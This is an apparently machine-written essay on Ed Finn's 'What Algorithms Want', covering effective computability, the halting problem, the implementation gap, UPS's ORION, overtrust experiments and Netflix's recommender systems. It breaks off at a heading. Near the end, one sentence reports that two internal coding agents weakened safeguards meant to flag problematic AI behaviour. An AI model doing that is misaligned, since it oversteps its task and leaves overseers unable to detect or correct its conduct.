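# Ed Finn's "What Algorithms Want": effective computability, the implementation gap and culture machines

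## The book and its starting point: what can be computed

*What Algorithms Want: Imagination in the Age of Computing* (2017), by the literary scholar Ed Finn, is about what happens to culture when computer programs recommend films, rank news and answer questions. Finn begins with the idea, from mathematical logic, of a problem someone can solve by following fixed rules, and ends by proposing how the humanities should study systems like those of Google and Netflix. He argues that an algorithm in use is never only mathematics. He calls the whole combination of code, hardware, firms and users a "culture machine", and thinks people habitually mistake it for something much simpler.

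Finn studied comparative literature at Princeton, where he also earned a certificate in applications of computing, and completed a doctorate in English at Stanford in 2011. His early articles mapped the digital networks around novelists such as Toni Morrison. Since 2012 he has directed the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University. MIT Press published the book in 2017, and Spanish, Italian, Turkish and Korean editions followed. After an introduction, the first chapter discusses what an algorithm is. The next four chapters examine cases: Apple's assistant Siri and Google's wish to build the talking computer from *Star Trek*; Netflix and its series *House of Cards*; *Cow Clicker*, a satirical Facebook game, and paid work that uses game techniques; and Bitcoin and automated trading. The book ends with a coda on the "algorithmic imagination".

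### Algorithm, abstraction, implementation

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps for solving a problem, such as long division or a procedure for putting a stack of cards in alphabetical order. Finn's practical definition is looser, "a method for solving a problem", and Reader (2020), in *Review of 'What Algorithms Want'*, repeats the familiar comparison with a recipe. The comparison is good up to a point, but a recipe can include a step like "season to taste", which an algorithm in the strict sense can't, because it leaves the cook to decide what the step is.

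An abstraction is a model that keeps some features of a thing and drops the rest. A diagram of an underground railway, for example, keeps the order of the stations but drops the distances between them. Computers rely on layers of abstraction. As Kara (2017) summarises Finn in *Culture on Alien Shores*, engineers treat differences in voltage as binary digits, programmers write in languages that hide the digits, and the icons on a screen hide the program. Digital platforms add abstractions of friendship, taste and popularity.

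An algorithm's implementation is the code, machines, data, staff and rules that make it run. A laptop, a warehouse full of servers and a clerk with a card index can all follow the same sorting procedure, but the costs, errors and side effects will differ.

### What "effective" meant in 1936

Finn takes the phrase "effective computability" from logic, where an effective method is one that a person could carry out by rote. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions: the method consists of a finite number of exact instructions; following them without error produces the result in a finite number of steps; a human being could do this, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil; and the work requires no insight or ingenuity. The truth-table test in elementary logic, which checks whether a formula comes out true whatever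 the truth or falsity of its parts, meets all four. It still counts as effective when a formula has too many variables to test by hand, because the number of steps is finite even if no one could complete them in a lifetime.

The definition mentions a human being because in 1936 a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate. That year Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed exact definitions to replace the informal idea of rote calculation. Church used functions whose values come from a certain process of repeated substitution. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed set of instructions. The two definitions look very different, but they describe the same set of mathematical functions. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that this set contains every function whose values a person could find by an effective method.

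Church and Turing wanted the definition so they could prove that no mechanical method can decide whether any given formula of standard logic is provable. The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped for such a method, and in 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote that they expected a "computational treatment" of these formulas. After Church and Turing proved that no such method exists, Hilbert and Ackermann cut the sentence from their 1938 edition.

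The halting problem is the easiest example of how to prove such a thing. The task is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the modern argument, which goes like this.

Suppose someone has written a program H that always gets the answer right. For any program p and any input x, H outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not. Now use H as a component of another program, Q. Q takes the text of a program p and runs H to find out whether p would halt if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "no", Q stops at once. Then run Q on its own text:

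- If H outputs "yes", meaning that Q halts on Q, then Q loops for ever and H was wrong.
- If H outputs "no", meaning that Q does not halt on Q, then Q stops and H was wrong again.

So Q halts on Q exactly when it does not. Anyone can write the rest of Q in a few lines, so the contradiction means that H cannot exist. The problem is still well defined, since every program on every input either stops or doesn't, and people can often prove that a particular program stops. But no single effective method works for all programs.

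Stephen Kleene gave this self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Textbooks usually credit the argument to Turing's 1936 paper, but it does not appear there. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper never uses the word "halt" and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Turing proved that no effective method decides whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The undecidability of the halting problem follows so easily from that result that Hamkins and Nenu are willing to say he "essentially proved" it.

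### From a definition to a claim about culture

Finn told New Humanist that these results dismayed mathematicians, because the region of the calculable looked so small beside the rest of mathematics. It is small in an exact sense, since most real numbers have no program that generates their digits. All possible programs can be numbered first, second, third and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are too many real numbers to number in this way. Finn says that over time "we have continuously expanded this arena to incorporate more and more cultural life", and he mentions driving and computer vision. *Algorithms Are Redrawing the Space for Cultural Imagination*, an extract adapted from the book, adds trading stocks and suggesting dates to the list of "effectively computable" problems.

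Finn separates two attitudes toward this expansion. A pragmatist uses algorithms to solve particular problems and claims nothing further. Marshall, in a review also titled *What Algorithms Want*, quotes Finn's statement that such engineers "are agnostic about the universe as a system"; they want the search results that best fit a query. A computationalist holds that reality is itself a computation, so a good enough algorithm would reproduce a process, not just describe it. Gimse (2017), also reviewing the book, reads Finn as describing a historical shift from pragmatism to computationalism. Marshall describes the two as intertwined and both still current, which better fits Finn's use of the present tense for the engineers.

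Finn presents Leibniz as a forerunner of computationalism. Leibniz imagined a universal mathematical language for the laws of nature and hoped that people in a dispute, whether in physics, ethics or metaphysics, could one day say "Let us calculate" and see who was right. Finn's modern example is the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who holds that the behaviour of any system corresponds to a computation. In criticising this view, Finn follows the media theorist N. Katherine Hayles. Kara notes that he draws heavily on her work, traces computationalism to cybernetics (the mid-century study of control and feedback in machines and living things) as she does, and adds little new to the history.

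Finn does more than report that some people are computationalists. According to Kara, he holds that the engineers' definition of an algorithm as an "effective procedure" itself depends on a "deeper philosophical claim about the nature of the universe". This is hard to accept as it stands, because a person can use an algorithm to sort a list without believing that the universe computes. The 1936 thesis is about what a clerk can calculate with a pencil, not what the universe is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes some later theses of the same name as "at best very distant relatives" of the original.

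The history causes trouble too. Finn writes of a desire "to make everything computable" that is "embedded" in effective computability. Leibniz had that desire, and Hilbert had it for mathematics. Church and Turing made the notion precise and with it showed that the desire could not be satisfied, even for pure logic. (Wolfram is safer from this result than Leibniz. A universe that is one large computation would still contain programs like Q, and its inhabitants would still lack a general method for predicting them. But then Finn should not run Wolfram together, as he does in the New Humanist interview, with the idea that everything "is calculable, including human history". Being a computation and being predictable are different properties.)

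Finn can fairly claim that many people in and around the technology industry act as if the definition supported the metaphysics. In a passage that inkdroid's *culture machines* (2017) reproduces from page 34 of the book, he describes this as a matter of faith, writing that "we believe" that algorithms "embody and reproduce the mathematical substrate of reality". This is a claim about what people believe, so the evidence for it has to come from what they say and build, not from logic.

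### Has the computable grown?

The set of functions that a Turing machine can compute is as fixed as the set of prime numbers. Faster chips, larger data centres and cleverer programs cannot add to it. So if "this arena" means the set that Church and Turing defined in 1936, Finn's sentence about its continuous expansion is false.

Finn plainly means something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry also describes the scope of effective methods as widening "dramatically over the centuries", from rules of thumb for arithmetic to Siri and ChatGPT. People have found methods for functions that were computable all along, and they have built machines fast enough to make those methods worth running. They have also given more and more activities a computable stand-in, which is the development that matters most for Finn's purposes. Selisker, in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *What Algorithms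 Want by Ed Finn*, comes close to this when he describes algorithms, in Finn's account, as attempts to model problems in the real world and thus make them "effectively computable". For example, the average of a list of numbers was computable long before Netflix existed, but the decision to let a list of numbers stand for what people think of a film was new.

In the ASU News interview *What do algorithms really want?*, Finn remarked that two people who each give a film four stars out of five "might mean completely different things", and that the difference easily disappears into the numbers. Suppose one viewer means that the film was a pleasant way to pass a wet Sunday, and the other that it is a flawed masterpiece. Write a and b for the two opinions and f for the rule that turns an opinion into stars. Then f(a) = f(b) = 4. Let g be any calculation that takes the stars as its only input. Since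 the inputs are equal, the outputs are too, so g(f(a)) = g(f(b)). This holds however powerful g is, even for an imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem, because the difference between the opinions was lost when they were turned into stars.

The example shows that the limits on computation established in 1936 have little to do with the losses that trouble Finn. The halting problem is precisely stated, but no general method solves it. With "What did you think of the film?", many methods can process the reply once someone has decided what form it may take, but that decision is open to doubt. Similarly, we can't say whether taste is computable in Turing's sense until someone chooses a function to represent it, and the argument is then about that choice.

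A computationalist will want to reply that more data would give a richer f, which may well distinguish the two viewers. Netflix did move on from stars to records of what people watch, when and for how long, as Selisker recounts. Each refinement is still a stand-in, though, and Reader takes from Finn the general point that every abstraction has a remainder, the part someone leaves out to get a neat answer. How much the remainder matters depends on the purpose. When Google's engineers began using the speed of people's phones to measure traffic, they dropped almost everything about those people but lost very little that a driver needs. Similarly, a four-star rating may be enough for choosing tonight's film but much too little for judging what a culture values.

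Much of Finn's argument survives once the two senses are separated. He can still say that firms replace complicated things with simple, measurable ones, that this substitution spreads from one activity to the next, and that its users forget it has happened. These claims don't depend on Turing's work, but they do need evidence in each case that the substitute left out something that mattered, and the prestige of a theorem can't replace that evidence.

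Finn's boldest claim is less convincing. He writes in the extract that what "cannot be computed" also "cannot be fully integrated into the broader fabric of culture". In the logical sense this is wrong, because the halting problem cannot be computed and yet appears regularly in textbooks and popular science. In the looser sense it would mean that things without a good stand-in spread poorly through search engines and recommendation systems, which is plausible but much weaker than "cannot". Finn partly concedes this a few lines later, when he gives curators, editors and critics, who are also part of culture, the task of remembering what is missing from computational systems.

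Finn makes a similar slide when he claims, in a passage Marshall quotes, that the algorithm is "always bounded by implementation" because effective computability is central to its formal identity. The 1936 definition requires that somebody could carry out the steps, but it allows that person unlimited paper and time, which no implementation has. Real systems are limited by their machines and budgets, but we learn this by studying those systems, not from the definition.

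### Fazi's objection

Finn attributes the disorder to the world. He told New Humanist that programmers try to build self-contained universes of code with "perfect and predictable causality", and told ASU News that the mess comes in when people bring computation into a reality that is not an ideal space. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi disputes the idea that computation is orderly in itself. She criticizes media theorists influenced by Gilles Deleuze and does not name Finn among them, but her objection applies to him too.

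Fazi's 2018 book *Contingent Computation* describes computation as a process of "determining indeterminacy". *Machines That Create* (Fazi, 2024) restates the argument that formal procedures have an indeterminacy of their own, "prior to any application of them to life, art, society or culture". This indeterminacy is present even in a program that is doing exactly what it should, and Fazi distinguishes it from bugs, glitches, randomness and unpredictability. Her evidence is Turing's result together with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a formal system of axioms cannot prove some true statements. From these, she concludes in the 2018 book that "computation is made up of quantities, yet these quantities cannot be fully counted" (quoted in Díaz Alva, 2023, *Technics and Contingency*). Díaz Alva calls her position an "internality thesis" and contrasts it with the "externality thesis", which holds that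 contingency reaches computers only through their interactions with people and things. Finn's account, as far as it goes, is of the external kind.

Like Finn, Fazi rejects the belief that calculation can account for everything. She traces this belief from Leibniz to present-day theories of the universe as computation. She and Finn look for its failure in different places.

Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that searches for twin primes, pairs of prime numbers two apart such as 11 and 13, and prints one more digit each time it finds a pair. Every step is exact, yet whether the printing ever stops for good depends on whether there are infinitely many such pairs, which was an open question when they wrote. Finn writes of "perfect and predictable causality", but this program's causality is perfect even though its outcome may be impossible to predict. The halting problem shows that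 no general method can make such predictions for all programs. To this extent Fazi is right that the formal side is less transparent than Finn makes it sound.

But undecidable does not mean undetermined. Either there are infinitely many twin primes or there are not, and the program's rules determine everything it does. The theorems limit what a method can do. That looks like a limit on what anyone can find out, but Fazi has said that she does not mean unknowability. To get from the theorems to an indeterminacy in computation itself, she relies on Alfred North Whitehead's metaphysics, in which the world consists of processes that each settle something previously open. Readers who don't share that metaphysics can accept the theorems without accepting her conclusion. Hussain (2021), reviewing *Contingent Computation*, finds her use of Gödel and Turing ingenious but leaves open whether the result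 amounts to "an aesthetics of the real". Hansen (2024), in *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself*, rejects her starting point, as his title indicates.

If Fazi is entirely right, Finn has to give up the contrast between clean mathematics and a messy world, and a critic of algorithms would need to study formal procedures as a source of novelty in their own right, before considering users or companies. A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend and requires Finn to concede less. Even if a firm published all its code, its hardware never failed and its staff never intervened, outsiders would still have no general method for working out from the text of any such program everything it will eventually do. Some of the opacity that Finn attributes to the world would therefore remain even under these ideal conditions. The four-star problem would remain too,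 for an unrelated reason. A program that averages ratings stops promptly, and anyone can check its arithmetic, but inspecting the code won't reveal what the two viewers meant.

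## The gap between the imagined algorithm and the running system

Finn uses the term "implementation gap" for the difference between what people imagine an algorithm does and what the working system does. In a sentence from page 2 of the book, which Kara quotes, he calls it "the most important thing we need to know" about algorithmic systems and "the thing we most frequently misunderstand".

Finn had already tried out the idea in a 2016 Slate essay, *Algorithms Are Like Kirk, Not Spock*. The gap is between "what we imagine algorithms do in a perfect computational universe" and the compromises and workarounds that engineers need before the code works at scale. In *Star Trek*, the officer Spock reasons by strict logic, while Captain Kirk has to bargain with rival powers and get something done. Finn thinks the algorithms in use are much more like Kirk than like the Spock people imagine.

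Set out in steps, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. The algorithm people imagine is an abstraction, so it leaves out most of its surroundings.
2. A running system depends on those surroundings: servers, unreliable data, the staff who patch the code, and customers who do unexpected things.
3. People judge the running system by the abstraction.
4. So they misjudge it wherever the missing surroundings affect the result.

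The first two steps are hard to dispute. As Finn points out, even a search query takes hundreds or thousands of servers working together. But the claim that people judge a system by the abstraction is psychological and needs its own evidence.

### The travelling salesman and the delivery van

Finn's main example is the travelling salesman problem. Given n stops and the distances between them, the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits every stop once. In principle, a clerk could solve any case by listing all the routes and adding up the distances. If the starting point is fixed, the other stops can be visited in (n − 1)! orders, which is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Each loop is equally long in both directions, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different round trips.

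For 10 stops that makes 181,440 routes, which a laptop can check in a moment. For 20 stops it makes about 6.1 × 10^16, and a computer checking a billion routes a second would need nearly two years. For 25 stops the same computer would need nearly ten million years.

These figures reflect how slow it is to list every route, not how hard the problem is. A method from 1962 works out the best way to cover each smaller group of stops, stores the answer and reuses it. The work then grows roughly as n² × 2^n, which for 20 stops is about 420 million steps, or a few seconds. Specialised programs have even found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points, using a great deal of computer time. Still, nobody has found an exact method whose running time is guaranteed to grow no faster than a fixed power of n, or proved that none exists. Either discovery would settle the P versus NP question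 of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

A dispatcher who needs a route before the vans leave will usually settle for a good one. A simple program might start by building a route that always goes to the nearest unvisited stop. It then removes two legs, reconnects the pieces the other way round, and keeps the change if the route gets shorter. It repeats this until no such swap helps. The result is usually close to the best route, but the program can get stuck when any further improvement requires changing three or more legs at once.

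The American delivery company UPS invested hundreds of millions of dollars in ORION, a routing system that uses mathematics of this kind. Finn quotes Jack Levis, one of its architects, who told the Wall Street Journal that the project nearly died in 2007 because "it kept spitting out answers that we couldn't implement". The early versions aimed for the best mathematical result. But a business that receives parcels every day doesn't want the van at ten one morning and at five the next afternoon, and a customer waiting for frozen food needs it soon, even if that makes the route longer. The mathematical problem also treats all stops as identical points, though at one address the driver has to haul a heavy package on a handcart and at another has to avoid the owner's terrier. (The formula above has the same weakness. One-way streets can make a loop longer in one direction than in the other, and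 then it is wrong to divide by two.)

Printed out, ORION is about 1,000 pages long. Finn says it has hundreds of authors, or millions counting the customers who change the time and place of their deliveries while the system is running.

ORION's routes were unusable in 2007 because UPS had asked for the shortest route when it needed one that drivers and customers could live with. Approximation may also add some extra miles, but a perfect solver would not have fixed the main problem. Finn's term "implementation gap" covers both the wrong objective and the approximation, as well as ordinary faults. The Slate essay mentions Repricer Express, software that cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon to a penny, and programs that vet job applicants with hidden biases. A programmer can repair the pricing software by making it do what its developers intended. A biased hiring program may already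 do what its developers intended, in which case the repair has to start with what they chose to measure. Because the term covers problems that need such different repairs, it is useful as a warning but doesn't identify what to fix.

The ORION story also makes it unclear who Finn means by "we". Levis and his colleagues soon noticed the gap, because they had routes that nobody could drive. People who build such systems run into it constantly. If Finn is right that the gap is widely misunderstood, the misunderstanding must be mainly among customers, managers and officials, and he has to explain why they don't notice it.

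### Spells and cathedrals

Part of Finn's explanation is that people treat code as magic. A spell acts by being spoken. In a passage Kara quotes from the opening pages, Finn writes that people have always believed that some invocations "do not merely describe the world but make it". A command to delete a file resembles a spell in this way, because it deletes the file, whereas a recipe does nothing until somebody cooks. Finn begins the book with a quotation from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, which, as he told New Humanist, imagines an operating system for the human mind that someone can hack and reprogram.

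Finn also uses *Snow Crash* to correct the illusion. On page 50 he quotes its description of the rules of the Metaverse, the novel's virtual world, as "nothing but a protocol", which holds only as long as computers exchange information precisely, quickly and at the right times. Deleting a file likewise requires an operating system to interpret the command and a disk to respond to it. The media theorist Wendy Chun calls forgetting this "sourcery", a pun on "source". People treat source code, the text a programmer writes, as the source of everything the computer does, but the code does nothing until other software translates it and a machine runs it. Kara adds that computing and magic have historical links that Finn could have used. The *zairja*, an Arabic form of letter magic, was a forerunner of the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull's *Ars Magna*, which inspired Leibniz's plan for a calculus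 of reasoning.

The other image, the cathedral, comes from a 2015 Atlantic essay by the game designer and critic Ian Bogost. The Hedgehog Review's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* describes how he invites readers to replace the word "algorithm" with "God" whenever someone talks about algorithms and see whether the sense changes. Bogost thinks it often doesn't. In a passage reproduced on the blog Afflictor, he calls "algorithm" slang for "mistaking multipart complex systems for simple, singular ones". He prefers to think of algorithms as caricatures. According to another excerpt, in Afflictor's *Algorithms Are Simplifications, Or Distortions*, they keep some of a system's logic, discard the rest, and rely on other machines and materials for the work that isn't computation.

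Finn likes the comparison between software and cathedrals up to a point. He told New Humanist a joke from a 1980s computer conference, that the two are much the same because first we build them and then we pray. In both, he says, an imposing front draws attention away from hidden parts that matter more. But people think of a cathedral as finished, while a platform such as Netflix changes constantly and looks different to each user. Finn describes such systems as "observing us while we observe them". The constant changes make the gap harder to study, because a user who has worked out how a news feed behaves may have learned about a version that no longer exists.

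Finn also gives non-religious explanations. In *Algorithm of the Enlightenment* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), he blames users for being in love with "the romance of perfect computation", and says he has seen many parents repeat sentences to their phones with more patience than they have for their children. In the Slate essay, he points to the interests of companies and governments, for whom the best thing about the imaginary algorithm is that "there's nothing there to argue against". For example, a loan applicant rejected by a secret formula can't ask it for reasons and dispute them, as they could with a clerk.

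Secrecy would produce much of the behaviour that Finn and Bogost describe even if nobody had any faith in computers. An applicant refused under a secret formula may think the formula is stupid and still have no way to challenge it. People's compliance with algorithms is therefore poor evidence that they revere them. Better evidence would show what people believe about a system and whether those beliefs change what they do.

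### Two experiments on misplaced belief

In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) describes a slide "from a rational to a religious relationship with computation", in which people, at worst, treat black boxes as infallible gods. He cites a study of simulated drone strikes, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024).

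Participants saw eight aerial photographs in quick succession, each for 650 milliseconds and each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half of the 12 trials, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not know that its advice was random, and they received no feedback on their performance during the task.

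| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept the identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the decision about the missile when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

With only two possible answers, a robot that disagrees with a student is right exactly when the student is wrong. The students' first answers were right about 72% of the time, so the robot's random objections were right only about 28% of the time. The students would have done better to ignore them.

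However, they could not know that. Let p be the chance that the participant's answer is right and q the chance that the robot's is, and suppose their errors are independent. When the two disagree, either the participant is right and the robot wrong, with probability p(1 − q), or the robot is right and the participant wrong, with probability (1 − p)q. Switching to the robot's answer is more likely to be right when (1 − p)q > p(1 − q), which simplifies to q > p. So it makes sense to defer to a robot one believes to be better at the task. The online participants believed the robot was better, rating its ability at 3.78 on average on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85.

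Their mistake was in the rating. They had little evidence except the robot's manner and its introduction, in which it said it was programmed to process such images but could make mistakes. In fact, it did not process images. They judged a random process by a description of an image analyst, as Finn's argument predicts.

The study gives much less support to his talk of gods. The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. Students who switched to its answer reported a confidence of about 48 out of 100 afterwards, almost the same as before, which suggests they did not think it infallible. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a stranger. A humanlike body made little difference. Online participants changed 65.1% of the identifications disputed by a plain machine that gave its verdicts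 in a text box, and 67.9% of those disputed by an animated humanoid. These results don't show how trained drone crews would behave, and the task bore no resemblance to real military procedure.

People seem more sceptical when the advice is about ethics. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, compared a robot with a human adviser. Participants often doubted that a program could understand right and wrong, and none of those with the robot mentioned following it blindly. Their written explanations may differ from their actual reasons, but people could plausibly trust a machine to recognise a symbol and not to make a moral judgement. Some people do see past the abstraction, even when the stakes are very high. In the 2017 essay, Finn mentions Soviet and American officers in the Cold War who more than once saw incoming missiles on a computer display and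 had to work out that the cause was perhaps a flock of birds or a software glitch.

The other experiment, which Finn co-authored according to ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people spent about half an hour with a chatbot designed as a mental health companion. The researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about its users, and another that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. The descriptions did not reflect any difference between the programs.

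Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 79% of those told it was neutral and only 44% of those told it was manipulative. People told it was caring also rated its advice more highly. With GPT-3, expectations changed the conversations. People who expected kindness wrote more warmly and got warmer replies, while the opposite happened with suspicious people. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports that expectations had no effect with ELIZA, while MIT News says only that the effects were stronger with GPT-3.

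This is good evidence that a few sentences of description can change how people judge the same program. It also complicates Finn's distinction between the imagined algorithm and the real one. GPT-3 composes each reply from the conversation so far, so users' expectations affected the output through what they typed, and someone who expected warmth and received it was not simply mistaken.

The ratings, however, measure what users thought of the advice, not whether it helped them. The researchers also planted the beliefs just before a single conversation, whereas films and advertising shape beliefs over a lifetime. Fewer than half believed the unfavourable description, so warnings may do less to correct misplaced trust than one might hope.

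### Proofs and serving code in 2026

In the extract from the book, Finn wrote that algorithms got things wrong too often to make "a believable case for transcendent truth". This is out of date for mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

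A proof checker applies fixed rules to each line in turn and needs no insight, so it carries out an effective method in the strict sense of 1936. An AI can make any number of false starts while searching for a proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof uses only accepted axioms, and that the checking program is sound. These are much smaller jobs than reading the proof, and several people can do them independently, so nobody has to take the result on faith. In this case, the gap between the imagined procedure and the running one has almost closed.

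In his 2017 essay, Finn took up the mathematician Steven Strogatz's phrase "the end of insight" for a time when machines deliver answers that people can validate but not fully understand. No one is going to read 17 million lines. Even the 76,000-line version that followed within days, as Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is a lot to take in.

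Two days before Alpöge's release, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which reported much less consistent results for its own coding agents, programs that carry out computing tasks over many steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that between 1 August and 18 October its agents succeeded without human intervention 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which is a little harsh, because that 75% would include any tasks that agents finished with some human help.

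Serving code is implementation in Finn's most literal sense. It has to work on particular machines, under changing demand and alongside other people's software. Usually no checker can certify in advance that it will. That may be why agents do so much worse at it, though the percentages alone can't establish the cause.

The agents seem to have improved. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. If they learn which jobs an agent handles well and stop giving it the others, the rate goes up even if the agent stays the same. Finn described this kind of adaptation in the extract: whenever computers take a step towards mastering something, "humanity also takes a step to close the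 gap". People also still direct most of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August 2026, although researchers used them more at every stage.

Finn's gap also depends on what people expect, so a success rate alone doesn't measure it. A researcher who knows that agents usually need help with serving code, and checks their work, understands what they can do. A manager who hears about the Riemann hypothesis and concludes that the same sort of AI can look after the servers alone is badly mistaken. Better performance in one field can therefore widen the gap in another, if people assume that the AI is just as capable there.

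A success rate also doesn't measure what an agent does besides its task. According to an OpenAI incident report of 20 October, mentioned by EconoTimes, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Anyone who imagined that the agents only wrote the code they were asked for would have had no reason to check the safeguards.

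## Algorithms as culture machines

People who picture only the clean procedure may misjudge the running system, so they need a name for the whole. Finn calls it a "culture machine". On page 2 of the book, in a passage Kara quotes, he describes such machines as "complex assemblages of abstractions, processes, and people". At Netflix, the abstractions include star ratings and genres. The processes are the calculations that turn these into a ranked list, and the people are the subscribers, the engineers and the staff who label the films.

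In the definition on page 34, which inkdroid reproduces, Finn describes a machine that produces "culture at a macro-social level" and, at the same time, "cultural objects, processes, and experiences". A row of suggested films is a cultural object. If millions of people come to expect a whole series at once and watch it in a weekend, that is a macro-social change. Finn also places the machine "both within and beyond the reflexive barrier of effective computability". Roughly, he means that the program follows exact rules, but the people it affects do not, and their reactions come back to it as data.

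Finn calls the machine "porous" because of this two-way exchange. In a passage that Marshall quotes, he describes it as "ingesting and extruding cultural and computational structures" wherever it meets other systems. For example, when a subscriber gives up on a film after ten minutes, Netflix records this and slightly changes the next evening's home page, which then affects what the subscriber tries next.

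### Algorithm, software, machine

Computer scientists use "algorithm" more narrowly. Hill's *What an Algorithm Is* (2016) describes an algorithm as a finite, abstract and effective set of structured commands with a goal and preconditions. On this view, two programs in different languages can express the same algorithm, so neither the written instructions nor the running process is the algorithm itself. Software is the written form that a machine can execute. For machine learning, the statistician Kristian Lum, quoted in FlowingData (2021), also distinguishes the algorithm, which is the set of instructions for learning from data, from the model, which is the result of the learning.

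Matrix factorization, a method Netflix has used to predict ratings, is a good illustration. In its simplest form it gives each viewer a short list of numbers a₁, …, aₖ and each film a list b₁, …, bₖ, and predicts the viewer's rating as

r = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ.

If a viewer's numbers are 4 and 2 and a film's are 0.9 and 0.2, the predicted rating is (4 × 0.9) + (2 × 0.2) = 4 stars. The algorithm is the procedure that adjusts these numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings. The model is the finished set of numbers, and the software is Netflix's code for doing this. Finn's culture machine includes all three, along with the subscribers, the catalogue and the company.

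### Netflix from stars to streaming

When Netflix rented DVDs by post, it knew when a disc left and came back, but not whether anyone had watched it. Ted Sarandos, then its chief content officer, explained this in the Carsey-Wolf Center's *Interview with Ted Sarandos* (2012). Star ratings were therefore valuable, and in 2006 the company offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict them 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch.

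The contest measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Amatriain (2013), in *Big & Personal*, an account from inside Netflix, calls this a proxy question, which the company chose because it was easier to evaluate than the quality of recommendations. After a year and more than 2,000 hours of work, the leading team had improved on Cinematch by 8.43% with a combination of 107 algorithms. Netflix took the two best, matrix factorization (with an error of 0.8914 stars) and a type of neural network (0.8990). A blend of the two had an error of 0.88. Engineers then had to make the two algorithms work with more than five billion ratings instead of 100 million.

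Two years later another team won the million dollars by blending hundreds of models. Netflix never used the winning entry, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort and the company's interest had moved beyond predicting ratings. But the two earlier algorithms were still running in 2013, so Kara goes too far in saying that Netflix changed its system completely. Amatriain adds that people rate inconsistently, which limits how accurate any algorithm can be, and that this limit is fairly close to the contest's target.

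Streaming gave Netflix a record of what each subscriber tried, and of the moment they turned it off. The task became ranking titles. Amatriain gives a deliberately simple formula for the score of video v for user u:

score(u, v) = w₁p(v) + w₂r(u, v) + b,

where p is the video's popularity, r is the predicted rating, and the weights w₁ and w₂ come from past behaviour. Suppose two films have the same predicted rating for everyone, but one has had slightly more plays. If w₁ is positive, that film ranks higher, so more people notice it and play it, and p rises again. Its popularity is now partly a result of the ranking. This is Finn's loop in a form that someone can measure, and Netflix does keep records of what it showed, where, and how people responded.

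Netflix has said that 80% of viewing comes from recommendations, and van Es (2022) repeats the figure in *Netflix & Big Data*. The figure does not show what people would have watched without recommendations. Kellogg Insight (2026) describes research by Guy Aridor and colleagues, working with Netflix data scientists, on a model that separates a title's appeal from the recommender's influence. Finn's argument needs this kind of evidence, because a system that only predicts what people would have watched anyway changes little.

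### The taggers and their 76,897 genres

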